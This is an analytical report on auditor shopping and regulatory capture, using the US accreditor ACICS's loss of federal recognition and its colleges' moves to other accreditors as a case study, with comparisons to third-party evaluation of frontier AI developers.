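# Auditor shopping and capture in third-party AI assurance

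## How third-party assurance works and how it can fail

In third-party assurance, an outside body checks an organisation against a standard and tells others the result. Accreditors do this for colleges, accounting firms for company accounts, testing laboratories for consumer goods, and a small number of specialist evaluators for AI models. It exists because the people who depend on an organisation usually cannot inspect it themselves, either because they lack the expertise or time or because they have no right to see confidential records. A well-known weakness is that in many of these markets the organisation chooses and pays its own checker, so it can look for a lenient one, and a checker that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

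### The four parties

An assurance provider examines an organisation, called the client, and issues a verdict. Relying parties act on that verdict without repeating the examination. Where a recognising body exists, it decides which providers' verdicts count.

US higher education has the full assurance chain. The client is a college, and its assurance provider is an accreditor, a private body that writes its own standards and typically reviews the college every five to ten years. The college needs the accreditor's approval before its students can receive federal grants and loans, which total more than $100 billion a year according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the rules for accreditors. The Secretary of Education, who heads the Department, decides which accreditors are reliable enough for this purpose. The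 Department therefore both recognises accreditors and relies on their verdicts when it pays out aid. Students also rely on these verdicts, though few read them.

The chain for an AI developer is shorter. A company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) may invite a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research to test a model before release. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators are the relying parties. At the end of 2025, the chain had no recognising body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urged lawmakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after the Enron scandal to police company auditors. Some AI audit laws and bills would fill the gap, as would the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, in which a government licenses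 or approves private bodies to assess AI developers or products. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, describes it in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* as based on outcomes and markets.

### Auditor shopping and its lookalikes

A client is auditor shopping when it chooses or switches to an assurance provider because it expects a more favourable verdict. The definition depends on the client's motive, so it applies even if the verdict turns out to be harsh.

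The US Securities and Exchange Commission similarly defines shopping in company accounts as the search for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that suits the firm's targets, even if this might make its reporting less reliable (quoted in ECGI's *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*). Under this definition, a client can shop for agreement on a single estimate in the accounts without seeking a particular overall opinion. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), a summary of research on distressed US companies, counts a firm as a shopper even if it keeps its current auditor, provided it first concluded that no other would treat it better.

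Many switches have nothing to do with leniency. A developer worried about biological weapons may replace a generalist evaluator with one that employs biologists. A college may want an accreditor that understands its mission. *Change of Accreditors* (2024), a memo from accreditors to federal rule-makers, supports switches that serve a college's mission, students or quality, and distinguishes them from switches made to escape a sanction.

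Since 1992, American law has also tried to separate legitimate changes of accreditor from shopping for a lenient one. In 1991, a Senate subcommittee reported that some for-profit colleges held two accreditations so that they would keep receiving federal money if one accreditor found violations. New America's *Trump's Accreditation Guidance Sidesteps Core Higher Ed Safeguards* (2025) recounts that Congress responded by requiring colleges to get federal approval to switch accreditors. The U.S. Department of Education's *Changes to the Approval Process for Changing Accrediting Agencies* (2025) restates that a college must send the Secretary of Education its earlier accreditation records and show "reasonable cause" for leaving.

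Under the 2026 rule, the Secretary will interpret that duty generously, treating the cause as reasonable unless the college is switching to evade federal law, to avoid or delay enforcement or oversight by the Department or an accreditor, to gain eligibility for aid by misrepresentation or other unlawful means, or otherwise to undermine the integrity of the aid programmes. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reported that the Department made "no substantive changes" between the August draft and the final text. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its exceptions cover a college that switches to escape probation. A college in good standing that switches because the next accreditor requires less is also shopping, but it is much less clear that the exceptions would cover it.

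A cheap audit is often cheap because it finds less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest audit they would accept for a frontier developer would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level up $1 million or more. The lighter audit relies heavily on what the company's own staff say, so a developer that chooses it may be trying to save money, avoid questions, or both.

A developer can also keep a respected, strict evaluator but limit what it may examine. As an example of what a light audit could conclude, Brundage and colleagues offer a finding that three weeks of testing through an API (the interface through which customers' software queries a model) turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Even if the evaluator were excellent and the finding true, a relying party would learn nothing from it about the company's security or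 the models it uses internally. Assigning evaluators by lot would stop a developer from picking a lenient one, but it wouldn't stop the developer from limiting the audit's scope.

Researchers have the most trouble telling shopping apart from client selection by providers. Strict providers may refuse or drop weak clients to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, which leaves those clients with more lenient providers. From outside this looks like shopping, even though the clients may have just wanted a provider that would take them. There is a hint of such sorting in the American Accounting Association's summary, which says the audit firms that took on more switching shoppers tended to be smaller, with less reputation to lose and less money for a plaintiff to win. Researchers can partly address the problem by checking who ended the relationship. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and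 Audit Market Competition* reports results for clients that dismissed their auditors, and finds that shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period and when auditors faced stiff competition.

### Capture

Capture is a lasting bias in the judgement of a provider or recognising body towards the interests of those it oversees. It is a condition of the overseer, whereas shopping is something a client does. Shopping can occur without capture, as when a client chooses among honest providers that differ only in strictness. Capture can also occur without shopping, because a monopoly provider, whom no client can leave, can still come to see things as its clients do. In practice each makes the other more likely, since threatening to go elsewhere is an effective way for a client to influence a provider's judgement.

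Fees are the most obvious route to capture. Brundage and colleagues think contracts should forbid payment that depends on the result, but the provider will still have next year's contract in mind. Staff may also go easy on a client they used to work for or hope to join, and many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would be checking. In AI, access matters at least as much as money. Developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model. An evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants can also lose access, so ending payment by developers would remove only part of the pressure.

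A shared outlook between reviewers and the colleges they review is harder to detect because it involves no bargain. US accreditation grew out of voluntary membership groups in which colleges reviewed one another, and people who run colleges may find the habits of other colleges reasonable. The Department of Education's rule addresses one version of this risk by requiring an accreditor to keep its dues, resources and decisions separate from any trade association that promotes the occupation its colleges train students for.

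A recognising body can also be captured, through lobbying by the providers and clients it oversees or through politicians who act for them. Florida may be an example. In 2021 the accreditor of the state's public colleges raised concerns about political interference in their governance, and Governor Ron DeSantis then pushed for a law requiring those colleges to change accreditor. Under the Department's 2025 guidance, such a state law is enough by itself to show reasonable cause for the change. This account comes from New America, a think tank that firmly opposes the guidance. If it is right, the government that controls the clients ordered them to leave an accreditor because it disliked the accreditor's questions, and the recognising body accepted the order.

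"Capture" describes the wider politics of the 2026 rule less well, because a government that bends recognition towards its own programme is not serving the colleges and accreditors it oversees. Accreditors must now consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and may not enforce diversity requirements that the administration regards as illegal. NPR's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) ties the rule to a 2023 campaign pledge to reclaim universities from the "radical left", and Blake (2026) headlined the news *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*. The Department answers that accreditors had drifted from student achievement into ideology. Bending recognition towards a political programme would still harm a relying party in much the same way as capture, because recognition would be weaker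 evidence that an accreditor's verdicts are accurate.

### What makes shopping possible

Auditor shopping is worth a client's trouble only if the client chooses its provider, providers reach different verdicts, every recognised approval carries the same legal weight, and relying parties cannot judge the quality of a provider's work. If any of these conditions is missing, the incentive shrinks. In education, for instance, a school would have no reason to shop if all accreditors reached the same verdict, and a lenient approval would be worth less if students could tell it from a strict one.

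The college accreditation market meets all four conditions. Colleges choose which accreditor to apply to. Congress has barred the Secretary of Education from regulating the content of accreditors' standards, so differences between those standards are built into the system. Approval by any recognised institutional accreditor can make a college eligible for the same federal aid. The verdict is close to pass or fail, which a Department official said in April 2026 gives students "very little useful information".

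That official was arguing for more competition. The Department believes that competition will lead accreditors to offer graded ratings, and that the government will find it easier to withdraw recognition from a bad accreditor if its colleges can move to another one. It does not expect accreditors to compete by lowering their standards, because all of them must still meet the federal minimum. To encourage competition, it has stopped requiring new accreditors to operate for two years before they apply for recognition.

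The third condition is the weak point. A graded rating may sway students, but federal aid stays all-or-nothing, so a college that mainly wants the aid gains nothing from a high grade. The U.S. Department of Education also acknowledges that causal evidence on switching accreditors is limited, since few colleges switch and those that do may differ from the rest. In its budget analysis of an earlier reform in 2019, the department acknowledged that colleges with poor results might find more lenient accreditors.

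At the end of 2025, AI developers chose their own evaluators, the evaluators' methods differed, and outsiders could hardly judge the work, since some developers' published safety reports did not name the evaluators. But the verdicts still had few legal consequences, so developers had less reason to shop for a favorable one than to control which evaluators got access and what they could publish. A law that accepted a report from any approved auditor would give the verdicts legal weight, and developers would then have more reason to shop.

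### What an AI evaluator examines

An AI assurance provider may examine a model, its safeguards or the company that developed it. Examining the model means testing what it can do, such as help make a pathogen or break into a network, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. Providers usually examine safeguards by trying to get past them. Examining the company means checking whether it followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most outside work so far has examined the model. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an early step towards assessing the company as a whole. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) adds training data, development procedures and management systems to what an auditor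 could be asked to check.

They also ask whether the threshold for a pass should be 50%, 80% or 81%. Nobody had settled this when they wrote, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc.

Leniency is hard to prove in such a field. If an accreditor passes a college that falls short of a written threshold, a second assessor can show it. But when an evaluator reports no dangerous capability in a model, the report can read the same whether the model lacks the capability or the evaluator didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Company accounts have a milder form of the problem. Honest auditors disagree about estimates such as the useful life of a machine, which, as ECGI points out, gives a manager a respectable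 reason to look for a more agreeable auditor. Developers' own promises are often too vague to check. Relying parties also can't place much confidence in an evaluator's credentials because, as Faveri and colleagues warn, the bodies that train and certify AI auditors may compete by making their certificates cheaper and quicker to get.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a company shopped for an auditor depends on why it chose that auditor, and whether the auditor was lenient depends on what an accurate check would have found. Outsiders seldom observe either directly, so it matters what kind of evidence supports a claim of shopping or leniency.

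A case record, such as the file on ACICS, an accreditor that lost its federal recognition, can show what a provider knew, what it approved and how its overseers reacted, but not how common such conduct is. Data that track colleges from one accreditor to another show which way they move without explaining why. Legal texts establish who may choose an assessor and what follows from a verdict, but they don't show how clients use their freedom to choose.

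Theory shows what self-interested clients and providers would do under stated assumptions. It is most useful for identifying which condition a result depends on, but it cannot show whether a real market meets the assumptions. Market data cover thousands of clients, but researchers usually have to infer the motive. In the research that the American Accounting Association describes, the researchers modelled whether keeping or dropping its auditor would better help each company avoid a warning about its survival, and counted the company as a shopper if it had made that choice. They did not ask managers why they made the choice, and some of those companies will have had other reasons.

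A field experiment comes closest to establishing causation. Researchers can assign providers to clients at random, so that clients' motives don't bias the comparison, and have a second, independent assessor re-check the work to measure how inaccurate the original verdicts were. Such experiments are rare. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on alternatives to payment by the client, and a result from one industry in one country may not apply to AI assurance, where there are only a handful of developers and not many more evaluators.

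## How a US college accreditor lost its recognition

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited mainly for-profit career colleges. The US Department of Education found problems with it in 2011, terminated its recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and terminated it again in 2021. An appeal delayed the second termination until August 2022. Each step produced a written decision, so there is an unusually detailed record of what this assurance provider knew and approved, and how the body that recognised it responded.

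### Fees, seats and federal money

ACICS was founded in 1912 and first gained federal recognition in 1956. In 2015 its approval gave colleges access to about $3.3 billion in federal grants and loans, according to *ACICS Must Go* (Miller, 2016), a report for the Center for American Progress. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and the report argued for ending ACICS's recognition, so the report's judgements and counts need checking.

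Published figures for ACICS's size in 2016 differ because sources counted different things. The largest, 725, is the number of campuses in the Department's data, including branches. For federal aid, the Department treats a main campus and its branches as one institution, so ITT Technical Institute's 140 campuses counted as two institutions. By that count, ACICS accredited 269 institutions. Miller removed 32 that had closed or were closing, leaving 237, and estimated that these belonged to about 174 owners or brands. Higher Ed Dive also gives 237 institutions for 2016, with about 361,000 students.

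ACICS depended on payments from the colleges it accredited. Many colleges left after it first lost recognition, and its revenue fell 88% from 2016 to 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Education's (2021) letter terminating its recognition for the second time. ACICS had cut its expenses by only 72% and was losing more than $1 million a year. An accreditor this dependent on its members has an obvious reason not to expel a large one, though we can't tell from its accounts whether ACICS ever kept a college for that reason.

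People from colleges also took part in ACICS's decisions, as federal criteria partly require. The criteria call for an accreditor's representatives to include academics, administrators and members of the public, and for controls on conflicts of interest. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Education found ACICS deficient in its representation of academics and administrators, its representation of the public, and its conflict-of-interest controls. The Department's second review, *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018), found that ACICS met the first two requirements but still fell short on conflicts of interest. By then ACICS had doubled the number of public members on its board.

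### What ACICS approved

Corinthian Colleges was a for-profit chain with ACICS-accredited campuses under the Everest name. ACICS renewed the accreditation of several of them in 2013, months before the Department began asking Corinthian for evidence of its job placement rates (the share of graduates who find suitable work). In June 2014 the Department delayed the company's aid payments, which effectively shut it down. Federal and California investigators later found that it had repeatedly falsified those rates. That November ACICS put two Corinthian campuses on its "honor roll". ACICS first publicly sanctioned the chain in late 2015, after the bankruptcy. Its director, Albert Gray, told senators that ACICS had found no evidence of Corinthian lying to students. He accepted that accreditors make mistakes but denied that this was one of them.

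Another accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC), accredited other Corinthian campuses and did somewhat more than ACICS. In December 2010 it ordered one campus to show why it should keep its accreditation, citing poor placement rates, and in 2014 it required independent verification of at least a quarter of the placements reported by its Corinthian campuses. But like ACICS, it did not withdraw accreditation before the Department acted. ACICS later told the Center that 106 reviews of Corinthian campuses had found 31 issues at 22 of them, and that nearly all had since been fixed.

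ITT Technical Institute was the other large failure. By 2015, state attorneys general, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating its parent company. ACICS did not order ITT to defend its accreditation until April 2016, and the chain closed later that year. In August 2022, the Education Department announced that it was cancelling nearly $4 billion of former ITT students' loans, Higher Ed Dive reported.

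The best-known figure about ACICS is Miller's count of 90 occasions between 2010 and 2015 on which it named a campus to its honour roll "around the same time" as a state or federal investigation. The honour recognised an excellent understanding of the accreditation process, not teaching quality. The timing is also looser than "around the same time" suggests. Miller's own list dates about 25 of the honours to 2009. ITT campuses received 22 of them between 2009 and 2011, but the ITT investigations on the list date from 2014 and 2015. Other matches are much closer. ACICS honoured 13 campuses of National College in 2011, the year Kentucky's attorney general sued the college, and five campuses of FastTrain College a year before the FBI raided it. A jury later convicted FastTrain's president of stealing federal aid. The list therefore shows that ACICS often praised companies that got into serious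 trouble at some point, but not that it knew of an investigation each time.

The 17 colleges and companies on the same list took in $5.7 billion of federal aid over three years, 52% of the aid that went to ACICS-approved colleges. Most of these cases had produced no finding or admission of fault.

At least one college seems to have moved to ACICS because ACICS had lower standards. In 2011 Westwood College moved several campuses from ACCSC to ACICS. ACCSC's director told a congressional committee that Westwood had openly said it could not meet ACCSC's standards, particularly on student achievement. ACCSC required 68% of graduates to find jobs, while ACICS required 60%. ACCSC also set a minimum for the share of students who finished, whereas ACICS set one only for the share who stayed enrolled. The director's testimony is rare evidence of a client's motive, but it is second-hand and comes from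 the accreditor that lost the client.

### How federal recognition works

The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021) sets out the procedure that applied to ACICS in 2016:

1. The accreditor applies at least once every five years, with evidence that it meets the Department's criteria. A new applicant must address more than 90 of them. An accreditor seeking renewal may have to address as few as 22, and can attest that it has made no changes that would put it in breach of the rest.
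2. Career staff in the Department analyse the application and send the accreditor a draft. It has at least 30 days to respond before they write a final analysis and recommendation.
3. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) discusses the case in public and makes its own recommendation. The Department, the House and the Senate each appoint six of its 18 members.
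4. A senior official chosen by the Secretary of Education decides within 90 days of that meeting. The official may renew recognition for up to five years or end it. If the accreditor could meet the criteria within 12 months, the official may instead continue recognition and demand a compliance report.
5. The accreditor may appeal to the Secretary. The appeal suspends the official's decision, and the Secretary has no deadline for deciding it.
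6. The accreditor may then sue in federal court. The Secretary's decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court orders otherwise.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Termination of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* explains that when an accreditor loses recognition, its colleges have 18 months to find another while still receiving federal aid. Congress has largely kept the federal government from setting the content of accreditors' standards, so most of the dispute over ACICS was about whether it applied its own standards.

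### The first termination, 2016

After NACIQI reviewed ACICS in June 2011, the Department continued ACICS's recognition but demanded a report on 14 criteria within 12 months. One staff concern was that ACICS did not properly evaluate student outcomes in individual programmes. ACICS promised more checks on placement rates. In June 2013 the Department accepted that ACICS complied in full and renewed its recognition for three years.

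Placement rates were again central when ACICS's recognition came up for renewal in 2016. Department staff found ACICS in breach of 21 criteria and concluded that it had "irrefutable evidence" of falsified or low placement rates at some colleges but had kept or renewed their accreditation. After the Department warned ACICS about aid fraud at the Michigan Jewish Institute, ACICS itself found numerous breaches there, but it renewed the institute's accreditation "with admonishment" and did not report its findings. NACIQI voted ten to three on 23 June to end recognition. The senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King upheld the decision on 12 December, relying on at least five criteria that concerned ACICS's standards and how it applied, monitored, enforced and reviewed them.

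In its defence, ACICS said that it had fixed, or would fix by August, 11 of the 21 problems, and that it could prove compliance with the rest by April 2017, within the 12 months the rules allowed. It had also replaced its president and five vice-presidents. The senior official answered that most of the repairs had begun only months earlier, and that new policies did not prove effective enforcement. In court, ACICS challenged the refusal to give it more time and appeared to concede that it was not disputing the findings of non-compliance.

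ACICS won its lawsuit on a procedural error. In March 2016, political appointees in the Under Secretary's office sent ACICS extra questions, and the Department gave it until 16 May to answer the second part. Staff warned that they could not review an answer that late before the June meeting, and told ACICS to be ready to return in the autumn. ACICS sent about 36,000 pages of documents, but the Department went ahead in June and never considered them. In March 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools v. United States Department* (2018) that failing to consider the documents broke the law, which requires the Secretary to consider all available relevant information. The court sent the case back.

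The director of the staff group later told the Office of Inspector General that his team would have reached the same conclusions without the extra questions. If he was right, the Department lost its case over evidence it did not need to request.

### The restoration, 2018

Eleven days after the ruling, Betsy DeVos, who had become Secretary under a new president, restored ACICS's recognition, backdated to December 2016, until the Department could reach a new decision. This time a new senior official reviewed the evidence alone, without a review by the career staff or NACIQI. With editing help from two Department lawyers, the official found ACICS in compliance with 19 of the 21 criteria, all except those on the competence of its representatives and conflicts of interest. On 21 November DeVos continued recognition, gave ACICS 12 months to fix both problems, and required further reports on four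 other criteria.

The new official had much more evidence to consider. ACICS had built a system that emailed graduates and employers up to three times over two weeks to confirm reported jobs, and marked a placement invalid if nobody replied. It had also set up a group to watch colleges at risk and added a data checker to site visits. In its 2018 response, the U.S. Department of Education treated these changes as real progress.

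It also disagreed with the 2016 decision about what an accreditor could fairly be blamed for. Allegations of false placement rates had contributed to 11 of the 21 findings, yet the 2016 staff report cited no final court judgments on the merits. Other accreditors had missed similar conduct, and the Department's own findings about Corinthian mostly concerned Heald College, which ACICS did not accredit. The Department had also tried and failed to agree on a standard definition of a job placement. These points are reasonable for Corinthian but less helpful for the Michigan Jewish Institute, where the complaint was that ACICS had found the problems and renewed its accreditation anyway.

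The Office of Inspector General tested six of the official's 21 conclusions and found that the evidence cited supported each of them and that the rules allowed the shortened procedure. It criticized the Department's guidelines for rarely specifying how much evidence was enough. For example, they didn't make clear whether an accreditor that acts only on problems other people discover counts as monitoring its colleges, so the answer depended on the single reviewer's judgment.

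### The second termination, 2021 and 2022

By the time ACICS filed its reports in December 2019, staff had opened a separate inquiry after press coverage of its finances and its treatment of two colleges. They opened another in February 2020. In January 2021 they reported 12 failings under seven criteria, several of which concerned the basic work of an accreditor. They found that ACICS gathered too little information on site visits, did too little analysis of its own and monitored ineffectively. It had also failed to document that three of its evaluators had received the required training.

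The monitoring evidence was the most damaging. ACICS's at-risk group had reported on seven colleges, and staff found that every concern had come from outside ACICS, through a regulator, another accreditor, a complaint or the press. ACICS visited one of the seven, Virginia International University, in January 2018, made ten findings, accepted the university's response and renewed its accreditation in August. That month, state inspectors visited and judged its online education "patently deficient", with rampant plagiarism and inflated grades. ACICS replied that a different team applying different standards months later would naturally reach different findings. The U.S. Department of Education accepted in its letter that the standards were not identical, but thought they overlapped enough for ACICS to have caught some of these problems.

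Reagan National University, a college in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, became the most notorious case. An ACICS team recorded 16 breaches there in February 2017. ACICS deferred its decision twice, then accredited the college for two years that December, although some breaches remained. A team returned in October 2019, when the college had about 70 students. It observed classes, spoke to students and staff, and recorded 28 breaches. ACICS began withdrawing accreditation. In February 2020, a *USA Today* reporter who had twice found the building closed contacted ACICS, which sent someone to check. The campus appeared abandoned, and the college gave up its accreditation the same day.

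ACICS objected that the newspaper had wrongly implied that Reagan never existed. It also noted that the college had never taken federal aid, and that no rule required an accreditor to check between scheduled contacts whether a college was still open. If the ACICS team's account of its October visit is right, the college was operating a few months before it was found empty. But ACICS had approved a college it knew to be in breach, and the number of breaches rose over the next two years.

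ACICS maintained throughout that it was at least in "substantial compliance". It described the training failure as a paperwork problem about three site visitors, forecast that it would break even by 2024 and complained that the Department held it to stricter standards than other accreditors. NACIQI voted seven to six against the staff's finding on ACICS's resources, but agreed with the other findings and recommended termination. On 2 June 2021 the senior official terminated recognition, overriding NACIQI on finances. The official also rejected the defence of substantial compliance because the 2018 order had required ACICS to comply in full.

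ACICS appealed, arguing that political prejudice had tainted the process (Career Education Review, *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*). The Secretary had recused himself, so Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten decided the appeal, rejecting it on 19 August 2022. She held that ACICS had still not fully met the criterion on the competence of its representatives, despite a further chance in 2018, and that this failing alone was enough to end recognition. A senior colleague told reporters that the decision did not rest on ACICS's history with Corinthian and ITT. In September ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve and would not go to court, but maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the criteria.

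### How far the case supports capture

Up to 2016, ACICS behaved much as a captured accreditor would. Its colleges funded it, it renewed and praised chains that were in trouble, and it defended its record on Corinthian after the chain collapsed. But there are other explanations. A college that falsifies its placement rates deceives its accreditor too, as the 2018 official pointed out. ACICS may have kept its standards low because it thought they suited its colleges' students, and it did blame poor results on the kinds of students who enrolled. Weak colleges may also have switched to ACICS after stricter accreditors put pressure on them, as Westwood's move suggests. Even Miller, who wanted ACICS gone, acknowledged that the cause was unknown, because ACICS had not published what its reviews of these colleges found.

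The state's visit to Virginia International University is the closest thing to a re-check of ACICS's review. It is good evidence that the review was inaccurate, even allowing for the different standards. But it doesn't show whether ACICS was reluctant to find fault or lacked the money or skill to do so, and ACICS had lost much of its income by 2018.

Conflicts of interest were one of the two failings that remained in 2018, but they were not among the findings in 2021. If the Department was right both times, ACICS fixed its conflict rules but kept missing serious problems at its colleges, which suggests that conflicts among its representatives were not the whole explanation. It is little help in judging the effect of fees, which ACICS needed more than ever. ACICS may also be unusual among accreditors, since it attracted so much scrutiny because large colleges it had approved had failed.

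### Where the eleven years went

The first termination became final five and a half years after the 2011 warning, and the last one more than five and a half years later.

| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 to June 2013 | 2 years | ACICS's chance to correct 14 criteria, and the review of its report |
| June 2013 to June 2016 | 3 years | Renewed recognition until the next scheduled review |
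| June to December 2016 | 6 months | Committee, senior official and appeal |
| December 2016 to April 2018 | 16 months | Lawsuit, with recognition withdrawn |
| April to November 2018 | 7 months | New review, with recognition restored |
| November 2018 to December 2019 | 13 months | ACICS's second chance to comply |
| December 2019 to June 2021 | 18 months | Staff inquiries, committee and senior official |
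| June 2021 to August 2022 | 14 months | Appeal, with recognition still in force |

The Department spent much of the first five years waiting for the next scheduled review of ACICS. Staff may examine an accreditor at any time if credible information raises doubts, so the rules did not require the wait. Corinthian collapsed in 2014, but the next full review of ACICS came on schedule in 2016.

Due process explains the responses, hearings and appeals, and the two periods in which ACICS could correct its failings. It also explains the lawsuit, but the Department made that much easier for ACICS to win by refusing to wait for the autumn 2016 meeting, which saved a few months but lost the Department its decision. In response to the Inspector General, the Department said that new rules had lengthened the review timetable by a year. This should make such a mistake less likely, but it will also slow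 ordinary reviews.

The effect of political change is clearest in 2018. The legal advocacy group Student Defense wrote in *Additional Evidence Submitted by ACICS to ED by May 30, 2018* that the court had returned the 2016 decision without cancelling it, and described DeVos's order as only "purporting" to restore recognition. DeVos relied on a rule that extends recognition while an appeal is undecided. The new administration chose to restore ACICS at once, without involving the staff and the committee, both of which had opposed it in 2016. Members of Congress also suspected that the official who conducted the new review had a conflict of interest, but the Office of Inspector General found that the Department had followed its ethics rules, which did not require the official to step aside. None of this proves that the 2018 decision was wrong on its evidence, but the previous administration probably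 would not have made the same decision.

The second termination is harder to attribute to politics. It came under President Biden, but staff had already disclosed several breaches in November 2020, while DeVos was still Secretary, and she had ordered two of the four reports behind the termination. The appeal was the slow stage. Marten took more than 13 months to decide it, whereas King had decided the 2016 appeal in less than three. In June 2022, Student Defense (2022) complained that ACICS was still operating a year after the official had terminated its recognition. Because appeals have no deadline, an accreditor that has lost at every earlier stage can keep its powers until the Secretary's office decides.

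The final termination moved far fewer students out of ACICS than the 2016 one, even though the Department had reversed the earlier decision. In August 2022 the Department counted 27 ACICS colleges with 3,800 students, about 1% of the number of students in 2016, as Ferguson (2022) reported. ACICS's own figure was 44 institutions with 67 campuses, probably because it included colleges that, like Reagan, took no federal aid. Most of the others had closed or found another accreditor. The 2016 termination had given them until 12 June 2018 to find one, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Dept of Education Restores Recognition Status of College Accrediting Organization* (2018), and DeVos restored ACICS only ten weeks before that date. By November 2018 ACICS was down to 97 members.

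## Where colleges went when they changed accreditor

After the Department of Education terminated ACICS's recognition in December 2016, every college that relied on ACICS accreditation for federal aid had 18 months to find another accreditor. Two think tanks, the Center for American Progress and Third Way, tracked where the colleges went. Third Way concluded that many poor performers had moved to another lax accreditor. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, largely because these colleges did not choose to leave ACICS.

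### Tracking 269 colleges

The Center for American Progress' *What's Up With ACICS Colleges?* used records the Department released in 2017 after a freedom of information request. Of the 269 institutions that had ACICS accreditation, 52 had already closed, announced plans to close or lost federal aid for other reasons. Another eight closed after the termination. Eleven had a new accreditor, and all but one had applied before the termination. There were 199 colleges with applications under way. ACCSC, the career-college accreditor that had also approved some Corinthian campuses, received 87 of these applications. The Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training (ACCET) received 47. The ACCET applicants enrolled slightly more students in total than the ACCSC applicants because they included two large chains. The Accrediting Bureau of Health Education Schools (ABHES) received 28.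 Only 17 colleges applied to the regional accreditors, each of which traditionally served universities in one part of the country.

The Center for American Progress then followed the colleges through accreditors' published decisions and the colleges' own websites. It found that by the deadline of 12 June 2018, 111 had a new accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 had found no other accreditor. These figures leave out 12 of the 269, which may have lost federal aid without closing. The 85 enrolled just under 111,000 students and had received $772 million in federal aid in 2016–17. The Center called them colleges that "only ACICS would accredit", but its data don't fully support this, because 72 of them had reached the last stage of review at another accreditor and some were still waiting for a decision.

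In *On to the Next*, written for Third Way several years later, Robinson and Klebs looked up each college on the same list in the Department's accreditation data. They found that 118 had closed or lost federal aid, and they could verify 131 of the other 151. Of those 131, 52 were with ACCSC, 28 were with ABHES, 29 had gone to other accreditors, and 22 were still searching for one in July 2022.

The list shows ACICS's members as of December 2016, although Robinson and Klebs date it to ACICS's restoration in 2018 and place the moves between then and 2022. Most of the moves probably followed the first termination, because by June 2018 ACCSC and ABHES had already approved nearly as many former ACICS colleges as Third Way later found accredited by them.

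| Accreditor | Applicants, spring 2017 | Applicants, June 2018 | Approved by June 2018 | Former ACICS colleges, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCSC | 87 | about 92 | 48 | 52 |
| ABHES | 28 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| ACCET | 47 | 44 | 3 | not reported |
| Council on Occupational Education | not reported | 13 | 10 | not reported |

The ACCSC figure for June 2018 and the Council's ten approvals are calculated from the percentages that the Center published.

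### The colleges that joined ACCSC

Robinson and Klebs also asked whether the colleges that went to ACCSC were worth what students paid. They compared an average student's out-of-pocket costs with how much more former students earn than a typical high school graduate in the same state. Of the 52 colleges, 41 had the necessary data, and nearly 60% of those, or about 24, showed no return. Median earnings among people who had completed their courses were $32,047. Eleven of the 52 were also on the Department's list for heightened cash monitoring, under which it more closely controls aid payments to colleges with financial or compliance problems.

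In 2021 Third Way had found no return at just over a quarter of the colleges ACCSC then accredited. The newcomers were therefore about twice as likely to fail the test, which is good evidence that ACCSC took in weaker colleges than it already had. Robinson and Klebs did not run the calculation for colleges that went to ABHES or elsewhere, so we can't tell whether weak colleges picked ACCSC in particular. Many of the former students whose earnings they used had probably enrolled while ACICS was still the accreditor.

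ACCSC could also have applied its rules accurately and still admitted these colleges. Its benchmarks covered completion and job placement, and a college can meet both even if its graduates' jobs pay badly. The returns figures are fair grounds for criticizing what ACCSC measures, but they don't show that it ignored what it found.

### ACCET and the Delta campuses

ACCET turned down colleges from two big chains, although it had a strong financial reason to be generous. Its applicants from ACICS had 135 campuses, more than the 103 it already accredited, and the Center worried in 2017 that growth on this scale would weaken its reviews. In October 2017 ACCET rejected the colleges of Delta Career Education Corporation because some programmes fell below its benchmarks for completion and job placement. In 2018 it refused Virginia College, owned by Education Corporation of America, after finding that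 31 of the college's 33 campuses missed its minimum standards for graduation and placement. The company complained that the review had covered fewer than half of its campuses and that some of the reports contained errors, and it appealed.

By the deadline ACCET had approved only three of its 44 applicants. That figure makes ACCET look stricter than it was, because it had repeatedly deferred decisions on Education Corporation's Brightwood campuses without refusing them, and a decision about one chain can cover several colleges. Even so, ACCET turned away a lot of business.

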